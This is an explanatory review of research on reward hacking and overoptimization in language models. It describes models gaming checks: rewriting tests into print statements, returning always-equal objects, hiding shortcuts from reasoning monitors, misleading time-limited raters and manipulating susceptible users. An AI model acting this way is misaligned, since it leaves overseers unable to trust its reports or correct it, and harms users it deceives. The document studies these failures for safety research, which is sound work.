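Hacking can take over quickly within a single run. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, rewarding it for passing an incomplete set of tests. One exploit was to return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The share of solutions that passed the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%. Clear hacks reached 25% of solutions around step 164 and eventually about 65%.

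The true pass rate started falling well before step 164, partly because many solutions passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full ones. Anyone running the full tests regularly would have had time to stop training.

Hacking can also seem to stop shortly before it becomes dominant. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, programming problems and permission to edit the program that tested their answers. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The prompt did not tell the models to edit the tests, but both went through the same three phases in all five repetitions.

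1. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote new tests that their own wrong answers failed.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that could not fail.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of problems when it could edit the tests. When it couldn't edit them, it solved only 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without editing permission. Attempts to rewrite the tests declined just before the collapse, which would have reassured anyone counting them.

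Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct solutions out of 256 responses could affect each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and brought hacking back sooner in both models. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama model still returned to hacking.

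A more capable model might hack less on the same problems, because it can earn the reward by solving them. But developers tend to give more capable models harder problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared five recent models on *Hack-Verifiable TextArena*, a set of games with built-in exploits, and found that most of them hacked more as the task became harder.

Whether a policy learns to cheat also depends on its training before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either find the answer or edit the files that checked it. Only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 190 happened to contain cheating. All six still almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning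 Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, it did not learn to cheat.

A higher starting rate of hacking can make the fall come sooner, as in the earlier example of a rare exploit, but it isn't enough to predict when hacking will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a policy's responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start reached onset later. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same setup, and changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem.

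Sampling more responses per problem can make reward hacking start earlier, because training can only reinforce a hack that the policy has produced. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

Despite this variation, Deng and colleagues could forecast the typical onset. They fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new setups. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to order the training problems, which nearly doubled the time before onset.

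This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful side, because experience with a small model helped predict failure in a larger one. However, the small model had already shown the same exploit on the same set of problems, and the researchers had a program that could detect it. The method can't predict an exploit that only the larger model can find.

### New kinds of exploit and broader misalignment

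*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models progressing, as they become more capable, from padding and flattery to fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge, and eventually to tampering with the tests. If this is right, a smooth curve for padding would be little help in predicting tampering.

The experiments give mixed support to this picture. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria and found that the mix of errors barely changed during training. The policies mostly made the same kinds of errors more often, such as meeting only half of a two-part requirement. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model disabled the checker, while a 3-billion-parameter model changed the target number to one it could reach. But only the larger model had seen examples of cheating, so the difference may have nothing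 to do with size.

Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed a policy the same set of hacked solutions during training. The share its reasoning treated as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. The policy at first mistook hacks for solutions and later submitted hacks it could recognize, but this change took much of the training run.

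Hacking may also lead to misbehavior on unrelated tasks. Khalifa and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. If such misbehavior appeared as soon as hacking did, a small failure in one area could quickly become general.

Beigi and colleagues asked each saved version of their policy questions unrelated to programming and measured how often its answers were misaligned. They also tested how well the policy understood the exploits by asking whether a hacked solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. This understanding rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking and about 45 steps before misaligned answers, so hacking and broader misalignment appeared at almost the same time. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because both measures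 rise during training, but it leaves little time to notice the hacking and intervene before the misalignment begins.

### Whether finer measurement removes the jumps

Like the apparent jumps in ability discussed earlier, some of these takeovers might look gradual on a better scale. Deng and colleagues' simulator uses such a scale, log-odds, which is the logarithm of how likely one kind of response is relative to another. Suppose hacking starts at one in 1,000 responses and its log-odds rise by 0.1 at each training step.

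| Training step | Log-odds of hacking | Share of responses that are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 20 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 40 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 60 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 80 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 96% |

The log-odds of a hack rise in a straight line, although the share of hacks appears to jump after step 40. A developer who measured the share accurately at steps 0 and 20 could predict that jump. Measuring it accurately takes a lot of data, since 10,000 responses at step 0 would contain only about ten hacks. A program can check that many responses, but paying human raters to do it would be expensive, and they would have to recognize the hacks.

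Finer measurement also helps in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, because the hacking rate alone would not have shown which versions of the policy were about to hack much more. Among versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that understood the exploits well were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that understood them poorly.

Using a finer measure helps less in Wu and Tang's experiment. Counting attempted hacks is finer than counting successful ones, but attempts fell before they rose, so extrapolating from the early decline would have given the wrong answer. A coarse measure also doesn't explain the abrupt change in the highway example, because average commute time is already continuous. Testing more network sizes might reveal intermediate behavior, but there may not be much to find, because the car either merges or stays on the ramp.

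Correcting a policy may not restore it to its earlier state, even with enough warning. Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed reward with the true one when their policy was hacking about 40% of the time. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the policy's understanding of the exploits hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed reward, and hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Wolf and colleagues' advice to restart from the original policy may therefore apply here too, because a policy that has stopped hacking can resume it much faster than the original policy would develop it.

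## Errors of human raters that a gold reward model cannot show

Premise 4 of the hopeful argument is that the gold reward captures the errors that matter. A response can get a higher score than it deserves because the reward model mispredicts the judge who labeled its training data, or because the judge is wrong about the response. The total error is the sum of the two:

$$\text{proxy} - \text{true quality} = \underbrace{(\text{proxy} - \text{judge's rating})}_{\text{modeling gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{judge's rating} - \text{true quality})}_{\text{judging gap}}$$

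The policy that kept repeating itself about Seattle's airport exploited an error in the reward model, since any person reading the answer would have marked it down. A policy that invents a plausible citation exploits an error in the human rating if the rater doesn't look it up. Overoptimization curves can measure only the first kind of error, because they use the judge's rating as the true score.

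### Human ratings as the yardstick

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want, which they think includes philosophical problems about what people want. A simpler example is a robot hand whose raters saw it from only one camera angle. It learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to grasp the ball. A gold model trained on those raters' choices would score this trick highly, so the gold curve would rise as the hand learned it.

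Using human labelers instead of a gold model doesn't solve the problem, because the experiment still can't detect cases where the labelers' own ratings are wrong. John Wentworth has made this objection to the curve that Stiennon and colleagues measured, in which labelers' preference rose and then fell as optimization increased. He was writing in the voice of a fictional pessimist, though, and would not assert every line himself.

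Suppose raters like detailed citations but have no time to check them. The policy learns to make up citations, the reward model correctly predicts that raters will approve, and a new panel of raters approves too, so every measured score goes up. The same thing happens if raters share a popular misconception or prefer advice that works well this year but does great harm in thirty years. Wentworth's pessimist argues that iterative design typically fails in this way, because developers don't fix problems they haven't noticed.

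Raters can only mark down failures they recognize. A downturn in a human-judged curve is therefore good evidence that people can catch some kinds of overoptimization, but it can't be used to estimate how much they missed.

However, the objection doesn't show that the judging gap is large or that it grows suddenly. Testing either claim requires a better measure of quality than the ratings used in training. Researchers can get one by choosing questions with known answers and giving raters too little time or information to find those answers.

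### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does when raters have an incomplete view, as they did with the robot hand. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value, and $O(s)$ the part the rater sees. The rater considers each sequence of events $s'$ that might explain the view, gives it a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$, and rates the average:

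$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

With unlimited comparisons, a reward model trained in the usual way learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The modeling gap is then zero, but training still optimizes the policy for what raters believe happened rather than what happened.

For any policy, the average rating minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Unless a single policy is best on both measures, the policy that raters would score highest has a higher average rating and a lower average true value than the policy that is truly best. The difference between rating and true value is therefore larger for the top-rated policy, so raters must overestimate it more than the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

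Lang and colleagues call the harmful forms of these changes deceptive inflation and overjustification. Deceptive inflation, which requires no intention to deceive, means the policy raises its rating by making raters overestimate it more. Overjustification means the policy gives up some true value to show raters good work they would otherwise have missed. In an invented example, a coding agent has to repair a program, and the rater reads only the agent's report and the error log.

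| What the agent does | True value | Rater's estimate | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs everything, writes a short report | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Repairs most of it, writes a long report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs nothing, hides the error messages | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The rater's estimate is highest when the agent hides the errors. If the agent couldn't hide them, the rater would give its highest estimate to the long report, which lowers true value by 0.2. In an experiment that used this rater as its gold standard, gold reward would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 as the agent switched from repairing everything to repairing nothing.

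The theorem compares two optimal policies and doesn't describe the path between them, so it is compatible with either a gradual or an abrupt fall. It shows that better reward models and more comparisons can't correct judging errors that come from limits on what raters can see. Lang and colleagues discuss a theoretical proposal to model the raters' beliefs explicitly, so that training can correct for their limited view.

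### Raters with too little time

When answers are either right or wrong, the average overestimate is the chance that a policy gives a wrong answer and the rater accepts it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this mistake with real people on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

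They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of this task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

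Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program. They could read the passage or run the program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
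|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators did worse than chance at judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were on the same questions.

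The evaluators tried at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but just 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF. On the passages, trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

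Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself.

If the numbers are right, training would have looked successful in a conventional overoptimization experiment. Proxy reward and human approval rose together, so the curve would have shown no downturn, even though the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

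### The dispute over the passage experiments

The passage results are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward models didn't receive the passage. Under these conditions, the policy can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't score correctness, so the policy can learn little except to sound convincing. When they reran the original training, the policies picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

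They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near chance (50%) in the original experiment. When they again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as proxy reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but the small decline in the original experiment must also have had another cause.

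Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would catch the corrected model's remaining mistakes. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. About 30% to 35% of its problem descriptions had been cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, a limit that might encourage dense, hard-to-read code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect.

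That version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who ran the original experiments. They argue that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This is a reasonable defense of limiting the judge, since real raters often can't check everything, but a much weaker defense of limiting the policy. The worrying case is a policy that has more information than its judge and can either inform or mislead it. The policy and the judge both lacked enough information in the original passage experiments, and both had enough in the corrected one.

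The programming result is therefore better evidence of a judging gap. The passage results show what can happen when a judge can't check answers and the policy can't find them, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They dispute how strong the incentive is in standard training on annotators' ratings.

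### Strong students of weak supervisors

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tests the missing case, in which the model being trained knows more than its supervisor. The researchers used small language models to label training examples, trained larger models on those labels, and scored the larger models against the correct answers. The small model stands in for a fallible human rater, so researchers can see mistakes that the supervisor misses.

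They measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels the student recovered:

$$\text{Gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{strong model's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's errors would recover none of the gap.

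Student models usually did better than their supervisors. A GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on standard language tasks when the training method reinforced the student's own confident answers. Larger students also matched their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. This is evidence against the view that a more capable model always learns its supervisor's errors better.

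The students did much worse at reward modeling, where they had to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. They typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they could have achieved with correct labels. A strong reward model trained on poor labels therefore kept most of the disadvantage of having a poor supervisor.

Burns and colleagues also found that when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers could peak during the first pass through the data, then decline as it learned the supervisor's errors. The supervisor's labels alone would not have revealed the decline, because training increased the student's agreement with them.

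Two differences limit how far this applies to human raters. The students learned to imitate labels, and nobody then optimized a policy against the students, so the experiments don't measure what happens when optimization finds outputs that exploit a supervisor's mistakes. Human mistakes may also be easier for a language model to learn than a small model's mistakes, because its pretraining data contains so much human writing. Burns and colleagues raise this possibility, which would make their results too optimistic.

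### Two points instead of a curve

None of this work measures how human raters' errors change across many levels of optimization pressure. Wen and colleagues compared a policy before and after RLHF, and found that the share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Two measurements can't show whether that rise happened evenly throughout training or within a few updates.

Other experiments track true quality more closely but don't include human raters. Chandna and colleagues plotted accuracy during training, without a human study. Burns and colleagues tracked accuracy as student models learned from weak labels, without reinforcement learning. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments come closest to an overoptimization curve for the gap between judged and true quality. Quality declined gradually under a weak training judge, which is some support for gradual divergence.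 However, all the judges were language models, so the experiments would not have revealed mistakes the judges shared.

The same experiment would be feasible with people. At ten minutes each, judging 250 programs takes about 42 hours, so a curve with ten points would take a little over 400 hours. With 250 programs per point, the standard error of an approval rate is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a sudden change of the size Wen and colleagues found between their two policies. The experiment would need to record proxy reward, human approval and correctness at every point. If approval kept rising while correctness fell, the results would show the gap between them and how quickly it grew.

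The main obstacle to measuring raters' errors is that researchers need to know the right answer. They can check a program against hidden tests, but they have no equivalent for long-term advice or for research that no expert has yet evaluated. Raters are also most likely to be wrong on those tasks.

### Penalizing a model for visible shortcuts

Developers can try to help raters by showing them more, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A rater who can't spot a shortcut in a finished program may still notice a sentence where the model plans to take one. But this only helps if training doesn't change what the model writes about its shortcuts.

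*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. During that run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The shortcuts themselves seem to have become more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have become about four times as common, while anyone counting references to hacking in the reasoning would have seen a large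 improvement.

This was a small run that Google didn't use for any production model, and the published figures compare only its beginning and end. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably suppressed them in the first run. Google found the silent hacks because it could also examine the solutions, which human raters often can't do.

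## The claim that feedback fails once a model can predict its raters

The opposing view to the hopeful argument is that feedback rewards good behavior until a policy can accurately predict how its raters will judge a response, and rewards deception from then on. The writers most closely associated with this claim rarely put it so strongly. Most describe a problem that grows as models improve, and the sharp threshold comes from further assumptions.

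### Where the claim comes from

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, described the underlying problem in 2015. A program that labels pictures might work out what a picture shows, roughly as a person does, or it might predict which label a person would choose. The two programs would agree about almost every ordinary picture but might disagree about a picture of a note offering the viewer $100 to label it an apple. Some people would take the money, so the program that predicts people might call the note an apple, and a powerful enough search for apple pictures would turn up similar bribes. In this example, the trouble depends on which program the training produces, and Christiano doesn't give a level of capability at which it starts.

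In *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that the best predictor of human ratings will also predict the raters' mistakes. In item 20 of his list, he calls these mistakes "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that has learned them will predict the highest ratings for responses that cause raters to make them, and Yudkowsky thinks that perfectly maximizing such ratings would be fatal. Item 20 describes only this endpoint, not how quickly ratings and quality diverge before it.

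The expectation of an abrupt failure comes from other items on the list. Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems to stay hidden until models are dangerous, and several to appear at about the same time after a sharp gain in capability. His precedent is human evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants. That alignment survived the invention of farming but broke down during a short burst of technological change that included contraception. This is only one precedent, and it concerns what people want rather than how they are rated, so it is weak evidence about when a language model would begin to exploit its raters.

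*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) comes closer to describing a sharp threshold. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge each of the AI's plans by the camera footage it is predicted to produce, so replacing the diamond with a convincing fake looks as good as protecting it. To catch this, the developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people understand, because they need to know the right answers.

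A reporter could pass this training honestly, by translating what the AI has worked out into human terms. It could also pass as what Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a "human simulator", by saying what a person who watched the footage would believe. Both reporters give the same answers wherever people understand what happened, so the training data can't separate them. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator fits the labels better. Once the AI makes plans that people can't follow, the human simulator can say the diamond is safe when the honest reporter would reveal a theft.

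Christiano and colleagues warn that methods which rely on AI being unable to outsmart people "may break down very rapidly" as it becomes superhuman in important areas, possibly without a clear warning. They reject a training strategy if they can think of any case where it fails, however unlikely, so they present the human simulator as a counterexample, not a forecast. They also find it initially plausible that a reporter would learn to translate honestly, since the AI must already understand the situation to predict the footage. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano says many optimists he has talked to have a similar hope, but that he has traditionally avoided the strategy because he feared training would find the other solution.

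Ajeya Cotra extended the idea in 2022 by describing a model "playing the training game", which means doing whatever earns reward, including deceiving people when that earns more. To do this, the model needs situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how developers train it and what its raters can check. The sharp break in Cotra's account comes when people lose control of the system, which could be long after the model first learns to predict them.

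### How steady improvement could cause a sudden switch

A simple model shows how a small improvement in prediction could change behavior a great deal. Suppose an honest response earns a reward of 1, a deceptive response earns 1.5 if the raters miss the deception, and it earns −3 if they catch it. If the chance of escaping detection is $e$, the expected reward for deception is

$$1.5e - 3(1 - e) = 4.5e - 3$$

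This exceeds 1 when $e$ is above 8/9, or about 0.89. A policy that always picks the option with the higher expected reward therefore switches from honesty to deception as $e$ goes from 0.88 to 0.90, even if its chance of escaping detection has been rising steadily for years.

Real policies choose responses with some randomness. If developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, the policy that maximizes the result gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty in reward points per nat. The table assumes that the starting policy is equally likely to be honest or deceptive.

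| Chance of escaping detection | Deceptive responses, no penalty | Deceptive responses, β = 0.1 | Deceptive responses, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 80% | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| 85% | 0% | 15% | 46% |
| 90% | 100% | 62% | 51% |
| 95% | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 62% |

With the strong penalty, nothing sudden happens at 0.89, but with the weak one, most of the change happens between 80% and 95%. So the same rater model can produce either gradual or abrupt failure, depending on how strictly the policy maximizes reward.

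The average reward would not reveal the switch, because both options earn exactly 1 at the threshold. A chart of reward would bend upward there without jumping, while true quality would drop abruptly. But raters would catch one in nine of the deceptive responses, and a developer who read the lowest-rated responses would see the new behavior. Punishing deception more severely delays the switch and makes it harder to see. If a caught deception earned −30 instead of −3, the threshold would rise to 98.4%, and raters would catch only one deception in 63.

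So far the model treats every prompt alike, which leaves out the main advantage of a rater model: it lets a policy choose where to deceive. Suppose raters would miss a deception on 20% of prompts and catch it on the other 80%. A policy that can't tell these prompts apart escapes 20% of the time, and deception never pays. Now suppose its rater model predicts whether the raters will miss a deception on each prompt, and is right with probability $a$ whichever kind of prompt it is. When it predicts a miss, the chance of escaping is

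$$\frac{0.2a}{0.2a + 0.8(1 - a)}$$

This passes 8/9 when $a$ reaches 97%. A pure reward maximizer stays honest on every prompt as the rater model's accuracy improves from 90% to 96%. Just above 97%, it deceives on about 22% of prompts. Raters catch deception in about 2.4% of all its responses and give the rest high marks.

This is the clearest form of the threshold claim, and it depends on raters being equally fallible on every topic. If raters miss half of all deceptions on a topic, the policy needs a rater model that is only 89% accurate, but if they miss 5%, it needs one that is 99.3% accurate. If fallibility varies this way, deception would spread from topic to topic as the rater model improved, and average quality would fall in steps, much as it does when every prompt has its own exploit. The average would collapse at once only if something changed on many topics together. Situational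 awareness might cause this, because a policy that learns how its developers check its work can apply that knowledge to every topic.

### When most raters make the same mistake

Experiments on mislabeled data offer an example of a sharp change. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on mostly mislabeled data. On handwritten digits, a classifier could do well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any single wrong one. Optimists have asked why biased human ratings shouldn't be similarly harmless.

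The effect of label errors on accuracy depends on whether they favor the same wrong label. When they did, and that label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. This is probably because the classifier learns how often each label occurs and outputs the most common one. If the share of handwritten 1s labeled "7" rose from 40% to 60%, its answer for a handwritten 1 would switch from always "1" to always "7". A classifier that picked labels at random in the proportions it had learned would instead fall gradually from 60% to 40% correct.

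Systematic errors, then, don't cancel out as random ones do. John Wentworth reads the result as support for Yudkowsky's item 20, because on some questions most raters will choose an answer they would reject if they knew more. He also cautions that the experiment isn't very relevant either way. A critic replied that measured accuracy had begun to fall well before the tie, which the simple explanation doesn't predict, so even this change was partly gradual.

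The threshold in this experiment also depends on the labels, not the model, so a more capable classifier would have the same threshold. Harder tasks could move a policy across it, because the share of questions that most raters get wrong probably rises with difficulty.

### Simplicia and Doomimir

Wentworth and Zack M. Davis debated the overoptimization curves through two fictional characters. Davis wrote Simplicia, an optimist, and Wentworth spoke for Doomimir, a pessimist who objects to using human ratings as the standard.

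Simplicia cites the finding that policy size made almost no difference to overoptimization, and thinks the failures seen so far look more like the result of a weak reward model than of a cunning policy. For example, the summaries from one of Stiennon and colleagues' heavily optimized policies were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". She suspects that larger reward models would eliminate such failures, much as better image generators have eliminated visual glitches.

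Simplicia's main argument is that reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to repeat whatever earned reward in the past, and doesn't search all possible behavior for the highest reward. GPT-4 could describe a plan to bribe or threaten its raters, but there was no sign that it tried to do either. She compares this with a person who stays off heroin because they don't want to become an addict, even though the drug would be rewarding if they took it. If training rewards honesty while raters can still recognize it, the habit of honesty may last after they no longer can.

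In the switching model, a policy learns to deceive people only if it first produces some deceptive responses and is rewarded for them, even when deception would earn more reward than honesty. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and each training step raises the log-odds of deception by a tenth of its advantage in expected reward over honesty. If deception has a 90% chance of escaping detection, its advantage is 0.05 points, and it takes about 1,400 steps to reach half of all responses. If it always escapes detection, the advantage is 0.5 points and it takes about 140 steps. Below the threshold, where honesty has the higher expected reward, training makes deception rarer, perhaps so rare that the policy never produces it again. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a run that only just crosses the threshold would change slowly.

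Doomimir replies that bribes and threats are the wrong things to look for, because they don't work well. Wentworth draws on a Boy Scouts exercise in which each person tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Only two people succeeded, one by paying a dollar and Wentworth by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. A policy is likewise more likely to get a high rating by misleading a rater than by making promises it can't keep.

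He adds that raters' mistakes are simple enough for a model to learn, and that pretraining on human writing should make this easier. Simplicia hopes that a KL penalty will keep the policy close to a safe starting point. But the penalty only strongly discourages responses that the starting policy would rarely give, and the internet contains plenty of flattery and misleading argument. The penalty can still help a lot when deception starts out rare. In the switching model, if the starting policy deceives once in 1,000 responses and β is 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty deceives only 13% of the time, even when raters never catch it.

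Doomimir also says that models can learn to predict rater errors gradually, before they have anything like a complete model of the rater. He cites reports from people who work with RLHF that larger models exploit these errors more. Simplicia asks for details, and without them the reports are hard to weigh. But if Doomimir is right that the learning is gradual, an abrupt failure is less likely, because developers should see exploitation grow from one generation of models to the next, provided they can recognize it.

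Wentworth's position also includes an early, mild phase. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, he says that light optimization of human ratings would produce something like today's economy, in which people are visibly well off but often not very happy. In his example, a visitor to a theme park spends 95% of the day standing in line, but the lines make up perhaps 30% of what the visitor later remembers. A park that optimized for remembered enjoyment would have little reason to shorten the lines.

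Wentworth expects much worse from strong optimization because he thinks ratings are very far from what people want in many situations. In his view, an approximate reward would be fine if it were approximately right everywhere. Tyre objects that training on human ratings also rewards many things that are really good, and that a trillion varied examples might specify what people value accurately enough. Wentworth agrees that the AI would probably learn a humanlike concept of happiness, but he expects training on ratings to make it pursue high ratings instead. So a policy can understand both what people want and what they will reward, and Tyre and Wentworth disagree about which one will guide its actions.

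The weak-to-strong experiments, in which large models learned from the labels of smaller ones, offer some evidence on this claim, but the two sides interpret it differently. Wentworth estimated from the published charts that, on one set of tasks, the supervisor was right 60% of the time, and the student agreed with 90% of its correct labels and 70% of its wrong ones. By his count, the student was therefore wrong 34% of the time, with 28 percentage points copied from the supervisor and 6 from its own mistakes. Critics replied that a student trained on correct labels would also get some of those questions wrong, so copying can't account for all 28 points. They also noted that larger students copied fewer errors. However, the researchers found much more copying when they made the supervisor's errors easy to predict, which is how Yudkowsky describes human errors.

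### Evidence that models learn about their evaluators

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the models, though fairly small, learned to manipulate those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. An evaluation that averaged over all users could easily have missed the manipulation.

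With the invented payoffs above, targeting 2% of users would require a rater model more than 99.7% accurate. The models in the experiment managed to target that group anyway, probably because the simulated users gave clear signs of who they were, or because a mistaken attempt was penalized less than in the example. Real users may be harder to tell apart. Still, the result shows that a policy doesn't need superhuman ability to learn a useful rater model. Feedback failed in these simple chat models only for the people on whom manipulation worked, so being able to predict raters isn't enough to make feedback fail everywhere.

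Williams and colleagues also tried to remove the behavior with further safety training and with language-model judges that filtered out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. This pattern worries people who expect feedback to select for whatever raters overlook.

In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiments, which used a test program instead of a person as the evaluator, an accurate model of the evaluator did come shortly before a rapid change in behavior, but measuring that model's accuracy gave advance warning of the change.

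Researchers have also studied whether models can tell that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of 15 models, which ranged from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The two kinds of prompt were more clearly distinguishable in larger models, following a power law.

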